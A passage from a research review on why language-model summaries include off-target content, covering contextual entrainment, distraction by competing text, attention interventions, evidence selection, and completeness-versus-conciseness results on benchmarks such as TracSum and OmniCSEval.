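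For aims and side effects, nearly nine in ten citations were correct, but 28% of the claims about aims and 38% of those about side effects had no match in the reference. A sentence that reports side effects may also give the treatment arms and the number of patients, and a system that selects whole sentences can't leave those details out.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Unlike the writers in the last two versions, the writer in the second version received marked sentences and an instruction to use nothing else. Chu and colleagues think the instruction may be why precision held up, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the marking. This hardly matters for the full-context explanation, because both are ways of telling the model what to select without hiding any of the document.

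The gain in recall is probably smaller than the measured 12.7 points. A writer who saw the full abstract could spell out abbreviations that TRUE would otherwise have failed to match, so some of the measured gain may come from wording that was easier to score.

The experiment was also small, with 700 test items, and the team trained each version separately, so chance differences in training could account for a point or two of precision. The 1.2-point loss is too small to distinguish from zero. The nine-point difference between the second and fourth versions is harder to attribute to chance, though replicating it with several training runs would make it more convincing.

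The references are another weakness. Mistral Large was given the whole abstract when it drafted them, so if seeing the whole document does lead models to add loosely related details, some of those details may remain in the final references. A system that added the same details would then lose no precision. The four versions also learned from references of this kind, which would make them more likely to add such details. A fairer test would use references that people wrote from scratch.

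Still, the results are much easier to explain as a failure to select. *CARPAS* (2025) found a related weakness. It gave models a list of requested aspects that might not suit the document and asked them to correct the list before summarizing. The models relied too heavily on the number of aspects in the list. A model that treats every requested aspect as present may fill the space with related material, as GPT-3.5-Turbo often did when Tang and colleagues requested topics that a conversation barely touched.

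### Experiments on irrelevant text

The mechanism behind the full-context explanation is real, even if it is not the main cause. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for it. The study gave models short factual prompts with and without an extra sentence in front, and measured how that sentence changed the probability of each possible next token. A typical prompt was "Greece is located on the continent of", and the extra sentence might be "Japan is in Asia".

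Niu and colleagues found that all five models they tested gave higher probability to words that had appeared in the extra text. This happened whether the text was on a related subject, was on an unrelated one, or was a single random word such as "Promotion". They call the effect *contextual entrainment*. Because it occurs even with random words, it can't depend on the model treating the text as relevant.

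The increases were often between 10 and 100 times, but they started from very low probabilities, typically between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. A hundredfold increase from 1 in 100,000 gives 1 in 1,000, which would rarely change any single word. But a summary contains many words, and an off-target word has another chance to appear at each one.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the work to whole sentences and 26 models. They measured how much more likely a model was to produce a sentence after seeing it in the prompt. Copying weakens as models grow, but it does not disappear. A statement of opinion became about 50 times more likely per token for the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and about 28 times more likely for the largest, with 32 billion.

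The prompt also raised the probability of sentences that resembled it in topic or style but did not appear in it, and this effect was stronger in larger models. Liu and Chu interpret this as a shift from repeating words to following the topic. If the same is true of summaries, a large model may be less likely to copy an off-target sentence and more likely to write something loosely related to it.

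The effect also made some models' answers less accurate. For example, one prompt stated that Paris is part of France and then asked which country Tokyo is in. On questions of this type, adding the first statement lowered the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 44.7%. The accuracy of the instruction-tuned version, which was trained to follow requests, fell only from 79.2% to 73.0%, and the tuned version of Mistral-7B lost no accuracy. Both versions of each model received the same text, so training evidently made a large difference to how they used it.

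Entrainment also can't fully explain surplus because it raises the probability of every word in the source, including the words the summary needs. In the melanoma example, it makes both "533 patients" and "nivolumab" more likely, since both are in the abstract. Seeing the abstract can explain why both were available to the writer, but something else has to explain why the writer, when asked for the participants, didn't keep the first and leave out the second.

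### Competing text does more harm than neutral text

Several experiments have found that the damage from extra text depends heavily on what the text contains. If seeing the text were enough to cause the damage, any extra text should do about the same amount.

*The Distracting Effect* (2025) rates a passage as strongly distracting if a model, given only that passage, is likely to attempt an answer when it should decline. Adding a strongly distracting passage beside the correct one lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model. Weakly distracting passages lowered it much less. In *NanoKnow* (2026), when the passage with the answer was farthest from the question, a small open model's accuracy fell from 44.7% with one distracting passage to 37.8% with four.

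*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of neutral and competing text. Each prompt was a long text containing one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ending with a question about that code. The rest of the text was either neutral, such as random numbers or one repeated sentence, or competing, made of similar statements that gave codes for other things or a different code for the river. The text's length and the statement's position were the same in both conditions.

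A model with 1.5 billion parameters found the code at least 96% of the time in up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text. When the text contained competing statements, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more. Statements that gave the river a second code caused nearly all of the drop, while statements that shared only the format made little difference. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models tested were right at least 97% of the time when no statement gave a second code, and between 25% and 52% of the time when at least one did.

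An abstract rarely contradicts itself this directly, but several of its sentences can plausibly answer the same request. For example, a trial abstract may include how many patients enrolled, how many received each treatment and how many finished. This may be one reason TracSum precision was so low for outcomes, where many sentences qualify and the reference includes only some of them.

Researchers disagree about whether length alone harms performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports a test in which models could not attend to the extra text, but the text still separated the evidence from the question. Performance fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 hidden tokens. Liu repeated the procedure and found that hiding the text was itself harmful. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy at finding the code was about 50% with the neutral text hidden and above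 95% with the same text visible, probably because hiding text leaves long gaps in position that a model never encounters in training. Length may still matter for reasoning, since blank space also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. The dispute is not relevant to TracSum, because an abstract of 320 tokens is short.

Irrelevant text also makes newer and more capable models less accurate. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate economics problems, each in four versions. Adding an irrelevant passage lowered the chance of a correct answer by 12.3 percentage points, from under 60% on the unaltered problems. The study did not detect a smaller drop for reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer, than for the others.

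All these experiments test whether extra text stops a model from giving a right answer. TracSum measures a different failure, in which the model adds something unneeded to a right answer, such as correctly reporting the 533 patients and then mentioning the drugs. The experiments support the idea that irrelevant text influences what models write, but they don't show how much of the extra content in summaries comes from that influence.

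### What attention can and cannot show

Researchers often study distraction by looking at *attention*, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. A model contains hundreds of small units called attention heads. As the model produces a token, each head gives every earlier token a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. If the evidence has score s and the other tokens have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the weight on the evidence is

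e^s ÷ (e^s + e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)

This formula shows why a few competing statements can do more harm than a lot of neutral text. If the evidence has a score of 6 and a thousand unrelated tokens each have a score of −2, the evidence still gets about 75% of the weight. If the only other tokens are three that match as well as the evidence does, its share falls to 25%.

Liu measured these weights in more than 126,000 trials. With competing text, the share of attention on the correct statement fell from 51–77% to 17–31%. This share accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much performance the models lost, depending on the model, while length accounted for 2% to 8%. For one model, performance hardly changed until the share dropped to about 35%, then fell steeply.

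This makes attention a useful warning sign, but it doesn't establish a cause. Liu measured attention and performance in the same run without changing either directly, and calls the evidence "predictive, not causal". In texts without a rival statement, where losses were small, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation.

Researchers have to intervene inside the model to find causes. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put an irrelevant sentence about computers before prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". The added sentence lowered the model's score for "Berlin". The attention heads in the middle of the model that normally search for an answer gave that sentence little attention.

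The researchers then tried two interventions on all the heads in that part of the model. When they stopped the heads from attending to the irrelevant sentence as the model produced its answer, the score for "Berlin" barely recovered. When they replaced the heads' output with what it would have been without the sentence, the score regained 41% to 90% of what it had lost. The sentence was therefore affecting the answer by some route other than direct attention from those heads at that moment. Its content may have spread to other positions earlier in the computation.

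Kukreja and colleagues got better results with a narrower intervention. They identified about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, whose support for the right answer weakened as they attended to irrelevant text. Blocking those heads from attending to the surrounding text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks, including 63% on answering questions about a medical abstract with irrelevant abstracts added. The method largely preserved the benefit of helpful text. Similarly, Liu and Chu switched off 2% to 4% of heads, which roughly halved entrainment and improved accuracy in five of six models.

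These interventions show that part of the distraction depends on a few identifiable attention heads, at least in open models of moderate size. They also show why attention weights are weak evidence of what influenced a particular summary. A model that attends to the sentence about drugs while writing about participants may be using that sentence to work out who the participants were. The drugs may also influence the text indirectly, even if the model doesn't attend to that sentence. A simpler test is to delete the sentence from the abstract, generate the summary again and see what changes.

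### Selecting evidence before writing

If poor selection is the problem, a separate selection step should help. Methods with such a step are older than current language models, and *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) notes that they make it easier to trace a summary back to its source. It is less clear whether they make summaries more concise.

Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, tested selection on 300 US government reports from the GovReport dataset and 272 items from QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts. In the two-step method, a model first lists 30 key sentences. It then receives the document again with the list and writes a summary that is supposed to cover only the listed points. This closely resembles the second TracSum version, but without training the models for the task. The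 table compares the two-step method with simply asking for a summary.

| Dataset and model | Supported facts, direct | Supported facts, two-step | Tokens, direct | Tokens, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport, Llama3.1-8B | 78.8% | 83.4% | 532 | 566 |
| GovReport, Qwen3-8B | 90.0% | 91.1% | 491 | 709 |
| GovReport, Qwen3-32B | 90.3% | 90.0% | 453 | 620 |
| QMSum, Llama3.1-8B | 71.6% | 76.9% | 140 | 142 |
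| QMSum, Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 86.3% | 122 | 131 |
| QMSum, Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 83.4% | 132 | 144 |

The share of facts supported by the source rose in five of the six comparisons. The summaries also became longer in all six, by more than a third for the two Qwen models on government reports. ROUGE-L similarity to the human reference summaries improved by 1.7 to 4.1 points on the reports but hardly changed on the meetings. The study did not measure conciseness, so the extra length could be useful detail or unnecessary content.

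One of the published examples suggests that some of the extra content is unnecessary. In the reference summary, an industrial designer recommends a remote control with batteries instead of solar cells, titanium instead of rubber, and push buttons instead of a screen. The two-step summary includes the batteries, titanium and buttons, but also speech recognition and a spongy, fruit-shaped design. A list of 30 sentences is long for a four-sentence summary, and listing irrelevant sentences may even encourage a model to include them.

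The choice of sentences matters more than having a list. Du and colleagues also tried lists made by ContextCite, which finds the sentences that most influenced the model's original summary by removing parts of the source and measuring how much the probability of that summary changes. Summaries written from these lists had a lower share of supported facts than directly prompted summaries in all four comparisons. In the meetings, many of the influential sentences were uninformative.

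A stricter approach is to remove everything except the selected text. *Abstracts or full text?* (Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız, 2026) compares plain-language summaries that two small models wrote from a paper's abstract with ones they wrote from the full article. In the eLife dataset, the average abstract has 217 tokens and the average article about 14,000. Both models scored better overall with the abstract, but the overall score averages 11 measures, of which four concern readability and none concerns off-target content. Some individual measures were better with the full article. For example, without examples or extra training, Qwen3.5-0.8B had a ROUGE score on eLife papers of 0.40 from the full article and 0.31 from the abstract. Because the models are so small, the overall result may also reflect their difficulty with long texts more than the effect of selection.

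Removing text can make answers worse when the selector makes mistakes. *Look Twice* (2026) compares several ways of presenting evidence to models that answer questions about images. Keeping only the selected sentences helped considerably on one dataset, but on another it tended to remove supporting context that the model needed. The best method highlighted the most relevant sentences, discarded the least relevant and left the rest unmarked. *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs* (2026) keeps all the text and only adds tags around the important parts. It argues that strict selection can lose the "bridging information" that connects one piece of evidence to another.

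The abbreviation "RT" in TracSum is a small example of such a connection. One sentence of the abstract defines it as radiation therapy, and a later one reports how many participants received it, so a selector picking sentences about participants will reasonably choose only the later one.

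## When completeness and conciseness trade off, and when both improve

If poor selection is the main cause of off-target content, a model that selects better should write summaries that are both more complete and more concise. Researchers often describe completeness and conciseness as a trade-off, because a longer summary has room for more key facts but also for more other content. Both views can be correct, and a small calculation shows when each applies.

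### Adding one claim at a time

Suppose a source contains ten claims a summary could include, and five of them are key facts. The model can't identify those five with certainty, but it can estimate the probability that each claim is a key fact. It ranks the claims by this probability and adds them to the summary in order, starting with the most likely. The probabilities add up to five because there are five key facts.

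| Claims in the summary | Chance that the newest claim is a key fact | Expected key facts | Completeness | Conciseness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.95 | 19% | 95% | 31.7% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.85 | 37% | 93% | 52.9% |
| 3 | 80% | 2.65 | 53% | 88% | 66.3% |
| 4 | 65% | 3.30 | 66% | 83% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 50% | 3.80 | 76% | 76% | 76.0% |
| 6 | 40% | 4.20 | 84% | 70% | 76.4% |
| 7 | 30% | 4.50 | 90% | 64% | 75.0% |
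| 8 | 20% | 4.70 | 94% | 59% | 72.3% |
| 9 | 20% | 4.90 | 98% | 54% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 5.00 | 100% | 50% | 66.7% |

Completeness is the expected number of key facts divided by five. Conciseness, counted here in claims, is that expected number divided by the number of claims in the summary.

Completeness can only rise as the summary grows. Conciseness is the average of all the chances so far, and it falls because each new claim is no more likely to be a key fact than the ones before it. As long as the ranking stays the same, the model can only move between rows of the table, so it gains completeness by losing conciseness. The tradeoff also gets worse as the summary grows. The second claim adds 18 points of completeness and lowers conciseness by 2.5 points, while the tenth adds 2 points and lowers conciseness by more than 4. In an individual summary, conciseness doesn't fall steadily, because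 it rises a little whenever a doubtful claim turns out to be a key fact.

The two scores are equal when the summary has five claims, as many as there are key facts. More generally, completeness divided by conciseness equals the number of claims divided by the number of key facts. This ratio doesn't depend on how well the model selects.

The F1 score peaks at six claims, although the sixth has only a 40% chance of being a key fact. Adding a claim raises F1 whenever its chance of being a key fact is more than half the current F1 score. At an F1 of 76%, that threshold is 38%, so the sixth claim still raises the score. A developer who tunes a model for F1 will therefore encourage it to include some claims that are probably surplus.

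Suppose a better model ranks the same ten claims, and its chances are 100%, 95%, 95%, 90%, 70%, 25%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 5%. Its five-claim summary contains 4.5 key facts on average, so completeness and conciseness are both 90% instead of 76%. It could also stop at four claims and match the first model's completeness of 76% with a conciseness of 95%. This model still faces a trade-off, because adding a sixth claim would raise completeness to 95% but lower conciseness to 79%. However, every option is better than the first model's.

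The trade-off disappears if a model selects claims perfectly or at random. A perfect selector would reach 100% on both scores with five claims. A random selector would have an expected conciseness of 50% at any length, so it could write more to raise its expected completeness without becoming less concise on average.

When Tang and colleagues tested models on city council meetings in 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored higher than Vicuna-7B on both completeness and relevance while writing about a quarter less. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.74 for completeness and 0.91 for relevance with an average of 53 words, and Vicuna-7B scored 0.72 and 0.81 with 72 words.

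### Correlations between the two scores

In *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, Liu, Ding and Henao (2026) tried to measure the trade-off directly. They used FineSurE scores for 13,348 summaries from FeedSum, a collection of summaries by various models. They removed the summaries that scored 1 on both completeness and conciseness or 0 on both, kept those with at least one score above a threshold, and calculated the correlation between the two scores. The correlation was −0.04 with a threshold of 0.5 and −0.85 with a threshold of 0.9. They conclude that the trade-off gets stronger as either score approaches its maximum.

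The filter produces much of this pattern. It keeps only summaries with at least one high score, so a summary with low completeness must have high conciseness, and vice versa. Even two unrelated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a correlation of about −0.3 after the looser filter and −0.7 after the stricter one. The team also reports that the best combinations of the two scores lie along a downward slope. This is true by definition, because a combination that is lower on both scores than another can't be among the best.

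The figure of −0.04 is more informative because it suggests that when summaries come from different models, one score does little to predict the other. This makes sense if some models differ mainly in how much they write, which moves the scores in opposite directions, and others in how well they select content, which moves them in the same direction. A clearer test keeps the model the same and changes only the request.

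### Steering a single model

The same team trained three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to adjust the balance on request. The prompt asks for a summary "prioritizing completeness over conciseness", for the reverse, or for a balance of the two. For each document, the training uses 15 candidate summaries. Other models wrote 14 of them, and the model in training writes the last. FineSurE scores them all, and the model then adjusts its parameters to reduce the sum of three penalties, or losses:

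- The ranking loss compares every pair of candidates. It is zero if the model gives the better summary a sufficiently higher probability than the worse one. Otherwise the penalty is max(0, s_worse − s_better + margin), where s is the average log-probability per token and the margin grows with the distance between the two in the ranking.
- The score-raising loss compares the model's own summary with the best candidate. If its own summary scores lower, the penalty is the difference in score multiplied by the probability the model gave to that summary. The model can reduce this penalty by making such summaries less probable.
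- The ratio loss works in the same way but uses completeness divided by conciseness. It pushes this ratio up when the prompt favors completeness, down when it favors conciseness, and toward 1 when it asks for balance.

The ranking also has to reflect whether the request was for completeness or conciseness. A summary that scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.1 for conciseness has the same total as one with those scores reversed, or one that scores 0.5 for both. The team therefore adjusts each total slightly according to how much the summary favors the requested quality. With a weight of 0.1 and a request for completeness, the three totals become 1.08, 0.92 and 1.00.

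FineSurE counts sentences when it scores conciseness, so the ratio in the third loss depends partly on how many facts the model puts in each sentence. If the scores counted claims instead, the ratio would equal the number of claims divided by the number of key facts, and the loss would only control length.

The team tested the models on news articles, how-to guides and everyday conversations. The table gives completeness, then conciseness, for Llama-3.1-8B before and after the training. It also includes SummLLaMA, a similar-sized model that FineSurE's lead author and others had already trained on FeedSum to write better summaries in general.

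| Model | Request | Published scores | Estimate with perfect summaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | Completeness | 0.73 / 0.52 | 0.76 / 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | Balance | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.70 / 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | Conciseness | 0.57 / 0.76 | 0.68 / 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | Completeness | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | Balance | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
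| Llama-3.1-8B after training | Conciseness | 0.52 / 0.92 | 0.68 / 0.95 |
| SummLLaMA | Completeness | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.73 / 0.80 |
| SummLLaMA | Balance | 0.68 / 0.97 | 0.68 / 0.97 |
| SummLLaMA | Conciseness | 0.46 / 0.99 | 0.62 / 0.99 |

The last column is needed because the published averages cover different sets of summaries. When the request favored one measure, the team left out summaries that scored 1 on both, since no request could shift their balance. It kept them when the request was for balance. When SummLLaMA was asked for conciseness, 26% of its summaries were perfect and another 62% had an average completeness of 0.46. The estimate excludes the remaining 12%, which scored zero on both measures. Average completeness is then (0.62 × 0.46 + 0.26 × 1) ÷ 0.88, or about 0.62. The estimates use rounded figures, so they could be off by about a point.

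The original Llama model scored about 25 points higher on conciseness and about 8 points lower on completeness when the prompt favored conciseness than when it favored completeness. A user can therefore adjust the trade-off through the prompt alone, without any special training of the model.

When the model was asked to balance completeness and conciseness, training raised completeness from 0.70 to 0.75 and conciseness from 0.69 to 0.85. The calculation predicts this improvement in both for a model that ranks claims better.

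The ratio loss was meant to give control, but it contributed less than that purpose suggests. Training Llama with that loss alone hardly changed the scores. With the ranking and score-raising losses but no ratio loss, the balanced summaries scored 0.73 and 0.84. The ratio loss mattered more when the request was for conciseness, raising the published conciseness score from 0.84 to 0.92. The finished model also responded less to requests for completeness than the original did, because its summaries had become more concise in general.

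The team also checked the control with five annotators, who saw pairs of summaries of the same document and chose the more complete one. The summaries in each pair were written in response to different requests but had the same number of sentences. The annotators' choices matched the requests 85% of the time on average, though individual annotators ranged from 65% to 95%. The model was therefore doing more than adding or removing sentences, though it may still have been writing longer sentences.

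### The price of the last few points

SummLLaMA loses more completeness for each point of conciseness it gains as conciseness nears the maximum. Asking it for balance instead of completeness raised its conciseness by 17 points, from 0.80 to 0.97, and lowered its completeness by about 5. Asking for conciseness instead of balance raised conciseness by only 2 more points and lowered completeness by about 6. The published figures show a much larger fall in this second step, from 0.68 to 0.46, but most of that difference comes from leaving out the perfect summaries.

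A summary with a conciseness of 0.97 has almost no sentences that an editor could delete whole. To raise the score further, a model has to drop the few borderline sentences, many of which contain a key fact. Similarly, in the invented example, cutting a summary from two claims to one raises conciseness by 2.5 points but loses half the expected key facts.

SummLLaMA's conciseness may also be less impressive than it looks, because FineSurE produced both the scores in its training data and the test results. Liu, Ding and Henao repeated the test with G-Eval+, a judge that rates summaries from 1 to 5. With a request for balance, SummLLaMA scored lower than the original Llama model on both conciseness (3.82 against 3.94) and completeness (2.84 against 3.06). The newly trained Llama, which had improved on both measures under FineSurE, beat the original only on completeness, scoring 3.19, while its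 conciseness score was 3.89.

Faithfulness barely depended on the request. Averaged over the three requests, Llama's FineSurE faithfulness score was 0.82 both before and after training, and Qwen's stayed at 0.85. Mistral's fell from 0.90 to 0.81, although its G-Eval+ score did not change. Training for completeness and conciseness doesn't seem to improve faithfulness and may occasionally reduce it.

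### Results for 28 models

Zhou and colleagues used the OmniCSEval benchmark to compare 28 models, the newest from late 2025. They gave each model a conversation and the instruction "Summarize the above conversation", with no length limit and no mention of what to include.

Conciseness was higher than completeness for 27 of the 28 models. The exception was GPT-5, whose summaries included 81.7% of the key facts and had a key fact in 80.5% of their sentences. GPT-5 was the most complete model by eight points and was also more concise than the average model.

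The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Across the 28 models, overall completeness and conciseness scores have a correlation of about 0.65, so more complete models tended to be more concise too. The weakest models were poor at both. GPT-4.1-nano, for example, scored 42.6% for completeness and 70.1% for conciseness. The differences between models evidently come more from what they select than from how much they write.

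Reasoning models did especially well. The table shows completeness, conciseness and faithfulness for five pairs of models with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 60.1 / 75.8 / 96.2 | 71.7 / 83.4 / 95.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.8 / 76.9 / 95.3 | 68.9 / 83.6 / 93.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 57.3 / 81.4 / 95.5 | 61.7 / 85.8 / 95.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.2 / 77.6 / 94.2 | 60.0 / 81.6 / 93.8 |
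| Qwen3-8B | 50.9 / 76.6 / 92.9 | 56.8 / 81.3 / 92.6 |

Reasoning raised completeness and conciseness in all five pairs. The last three rows are the best evidence because each compares the same model with reasoning on and off. The models in the DeepSeek pair and the larger Qwen3 pair were trained separately, which may account for part of their bigger gains. Reasoning can also make up for a large difference in size. Qwen3-14B with reasoning was about as complete as the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 without it, and nearly five points more concise.

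Faithfulness did not improve in any pair, and it fell slightly in four. Zhou and colleagues give two faithfulness scores for DeepSeek-R1, 95.7% in their text and 95.3% in their main table. R1's scores for the six kinds of conversation average 95.7%, so the lower figure is probably a misprint. That would put R1 half a point below V3, a small drop next to its gains of 12 points in completeness and 8 in conciseness. Deciding what matters in a conversation and reporting it accurately seem to be separate skills.

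### Long conversations are harder

The benchmark covers six kinds of conversation, with 300 of each. The table averages the results over all 28 models and shows GPT-5 separately.

| Conversation | Average tokens | Average key facts | Completeness / conciseness, all models | Completeness / conciseness, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | 215 | 8.6 | 73 / 88 | 81.8 / 87.8 |
| Customer service | 266 | 9.9 | 78 / 84 | 91.1 / 83.5 |
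| Healthcare | 1,074 | 21.4 | 71 / 92 | 91.2 / 90.3 |
| Media interviews | 1,683 | 15.1 | 52 / 80 | 70.1 / 81.3 |
| Meetings | 10,261 | 19.5 | 44 / 63 | 80.7 / 63.6 |
| Screenplays | 12,868 | 17.6 | 42 / 68 | 75.1 / 76.7 |

Completeness and conciseness were both lowest for meetings and screenplays. The models must have been worse at finding the important points among hundreds of sentences, because writing too little about long conversations would not alone explain both low scores. It would have lowered completeness, but conciseness should have stayed the same or risen. Healthcare conversations were easier, perhaps because symptoms, test results and treatments are recognizably important wherever they occur.

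Most of the benefit of reasoning came from these long conversations. DeepSeek-R1's summaries of meetings were about 20 points more complete and 16 points more concise than V3's. For conversations about daily life, the gains were only 4 points and 1 point.

Among the strongest models, the trade-off reappeared in meeting summaries. GPT-5 included 80.7% of the key facts, far more than any other model, but more than a third of its sentences contained none. DeepSeek-R1 included only 53.9% of the key facts, but 74.4% of its sentences contained at least one. Both models select content well by the study's standards, so much of the difference between them probably comes from how much they wrote. Readers might prefer GPT-5's summary if they missed the meeting and R1's if they attended.

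### More thinking is not always better

The amount of thinking did not reliably predict the quality of the summaries. GPT-5-nano used the most thinking tokens of any model in the benchmark, but its summaries scored 8.5 points lower than GPT-5-mini's on completeness and almost 7 points lower on conciseness. GLM-4.6 did its longest thinking on the simplest conversations.

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, had GPT-5 summarize how-to guides, scientific papers and tables at thinking-effort levels from minimal to high. Two automatic measures of faithfulness fell as effort increased, while similarity to the reference summaries stayed about the same. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger thinking budget had no consistent effect. On scientific papers, one measure of its faithfulness was highest with a budget of 256 tokens and lowest with 1,024.

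These results fit the small losses of faithfulness in OmniCSEval, but reasoning models aren't necessarily less faithful overall. GPT-5 was more faithful than GPT-4.1 in both studies, though newer training may explain this better than reasoning does.

Yuan and Zhang also had people rate five systems from 1 to 5. One was GPT-5 with only an instruction to summarize. The other four used GPT-4.1 with different procedures.

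| System | Completeness | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.48 | 3.17 | 4.42 |
| GPT-4.1, summarizing in chunks first | 3.83 | 3.77 | 4.22 |
| GPT-4.1, simple instruction | 3.82 | 4.03 | 4.22 |
| GPT-4.1, choosing the best of several drafts | 3.72 | 4.20 | 4.27 |
| GPT-4.1, extracting sentences first | 2.77 | 4.42 | 3.98 |

The systems' order for conciseness is exactly the reverse of their order for completeness. This makes sense for the four GPT-4.1 systems, because changing the procedure mostly changed how much the same model included. Extracting sentences first made the summaries the most concise and by far the least complete. In one example, the source explains how to cut vegetables into thin sticks. The extracted sentences omit the final step, stacking the slices and cutting them again, and so does the summary.

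GPT-5's low rating for conciseness is harder to reconcile with its conciseness score on OmniCSEval, which was 80.5% compared with 74.0% for GPT-4.1. Differences in how conciseness was measured probably explain much of the discrepancy. A person who gives a single rating may mark down a long summary even if every sentence is useful, whereas OmniCSEval's score ignores length. Users who complain that a model is wordy may also be objecting to something the score doesn't measure, such as length.

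### Why TracSum showed the opposite pattern

Most models in TracSum were more complete than concise, while the opposite was true of nearly all those in OmniCSEval. The benchmarks differ in target size, scoring unit and source length, and each difference would tend to produce this contrast.

A typical TracSum reference has only a few claims, while a conversation in OmniCSEval has an average of 15 key facts and a maximum of 48. A model that tends to write a similar amount each time will write too much when there are few facts to cover and too little when there are many. The OmniCSEval results suggest that models do this. In five of the six kinds of conversation, multiplying average completeness by the average number of key facts gives between six and nine key facts per summary, although the number available ranged from 9 to 20. In healthcare conversations, the same calculation gives about 15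 per summary.

The unit of scoring may matter even more. TracSum counts claims, while OmniCSEval counts sentences. The summaries in OmniCSEval averaged roughly 22 claims but only about nine key facts. If each key fact corresponds to one claim, only about 40% of the claims carried a key fact. Conciseness scored by claims would then be about 40%, below the average completeness of 60%, so the models would have been more complete than concise, as in TracSum.

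This estimate is rough because some key facts may correspond to several claims, which would raise the 40%. But the instructions for extracting key facts and for splitting summaries into claims both specified indivisible units of information, so key facts and claims should be similar in size.

Source length also contributes. The conversations average about 4,400 tokens, nearly 14 times as many as the TracSum abstracts. Average completeness was 36 points lower for screenplays than for customer service conversations, while conciseness was only 16 points lower, so conciseness exceeds completeness by more when sources are long. In customer service, where the difference was smallest, five of the 28 models scored higher on completeness than on conciseness.

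Asking about a single topic doesn't always produce the TracSum pattern. Tang and colleagues also requested summaries of one topic at a time, but their models scored 0.76 to 0.91 for relevance and only 0.53 to 0.75 for completeness. Their prompt asked for fewer than 50 words, which left less room for off-topic material. Their relevance scoring was also lenient. Annotators rated relevance from 1 to 5, and the team converted every rating of 3 or more to 1, so a summary that was half off topic could still get full marks. Stricter scoring would have narrowed the gap.

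### How much people write

Human writers generally compress more than models do. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human summaries were shorter relative to the source in all five collections: Chinese novels, scientific papers, sets of news articles, recorded academic talks and European Union laws.

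Crowd workers who didn't know who had written the summaries rated the human ones, which were shorter, as more informative. Conciseness ratings were close, and only one of the five models differed from the human summaries by a statistically significant amount. People seem to have fit more of what readers wanted into less space, which would be a result of better selection according to the calculation at the start of this section. Their sentences were also denser, with more modifiers per noun and a more varied vocabulary.

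The models may have seen the human summaries in training, which could distort the comparison. The team therefore paid 81 people to write 120 new summaries without AI tools, with up to two hours for each. The human lead in informativeness grew in every collection, for example from 0.34 to 0.43 points for scientific papers.

The prompt made some difference. On a subset of 120 sources, when the models had only a one-sentence instruction, the human summaries beat theirs on informativeness 75% of the time and on conciseness 53% of the time. With the study's detailed prompts, which described what each kind of summary should cover, the models improved slightly on both measures, and the human win rates fell to 71% and 49%. When the prompt also told the models to list the three to five most important claims before writing, their summaries became more informative but less concise, with human win rates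 of 66% and 54%. These differences are small for a sample of this size, but they suggest that telling a model what to cover can improve both scores, while a planning step may mostly add content.

For scientific papers, the advantage of human summaries over model summaries grew with the length of the source. LLM judges scored the human summaries 0.18 points higher on informativeness for the shortest third of the papers and 0.54 points higher for the longest third. The lead in conciseness grew from 0.04 to 0.18 points. This matches the drop in both scores that Zhou and colleagues found for long conversations, and it suggests that people's ability to choose what to include declines less than models' as the source gets longer.

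The human references in OmniCSEval scored below every model, but they were measured against a list of key facts chosen mostly by Gemini. The crowd workers instead used their own sense of what was informative.

Islam and Oussalah (2026), in *A framework for evaluating factual consistency in automated text summarization*, compared summaries from eight models with human reference summaries of news, scientific papers and conversations. The models' summaries contained 2 to 10 times as many atomic facts as the human ones, with similar or better factual accuracy.

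Such a difference limits any conciseness score that uses the human summary as its standard. If a model's summary contains twice as many facts as the reference, at most half of them can match, assuming each reference fact matches only one in the summary. With ten times as many, the limit is 10%, even if every fact is accurate and useful. The excess was much smaller in TracSum, where GPT-4o's scores imply that it wrote roughly 12% more claims than the references contained. The two worked examples in the TracSum prompt may have shown the models how much to write, which an instruction to summarize doesn't do on its own.

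## Do training and grading reward longer answers?

A model may keep writing after it has covered the target partly because its training rewarded length. Poor selection can explain which extra details end up in a summary, but it doesn't fully explain why the model keeps going. Between 2020 and 2023, several teams found that training on preferences made models write more, and that a good part of the measured improvement came from the extra length. Recent results are more mixed, and some newer reward models penalize long answers.

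### How a preference for length gets into a model

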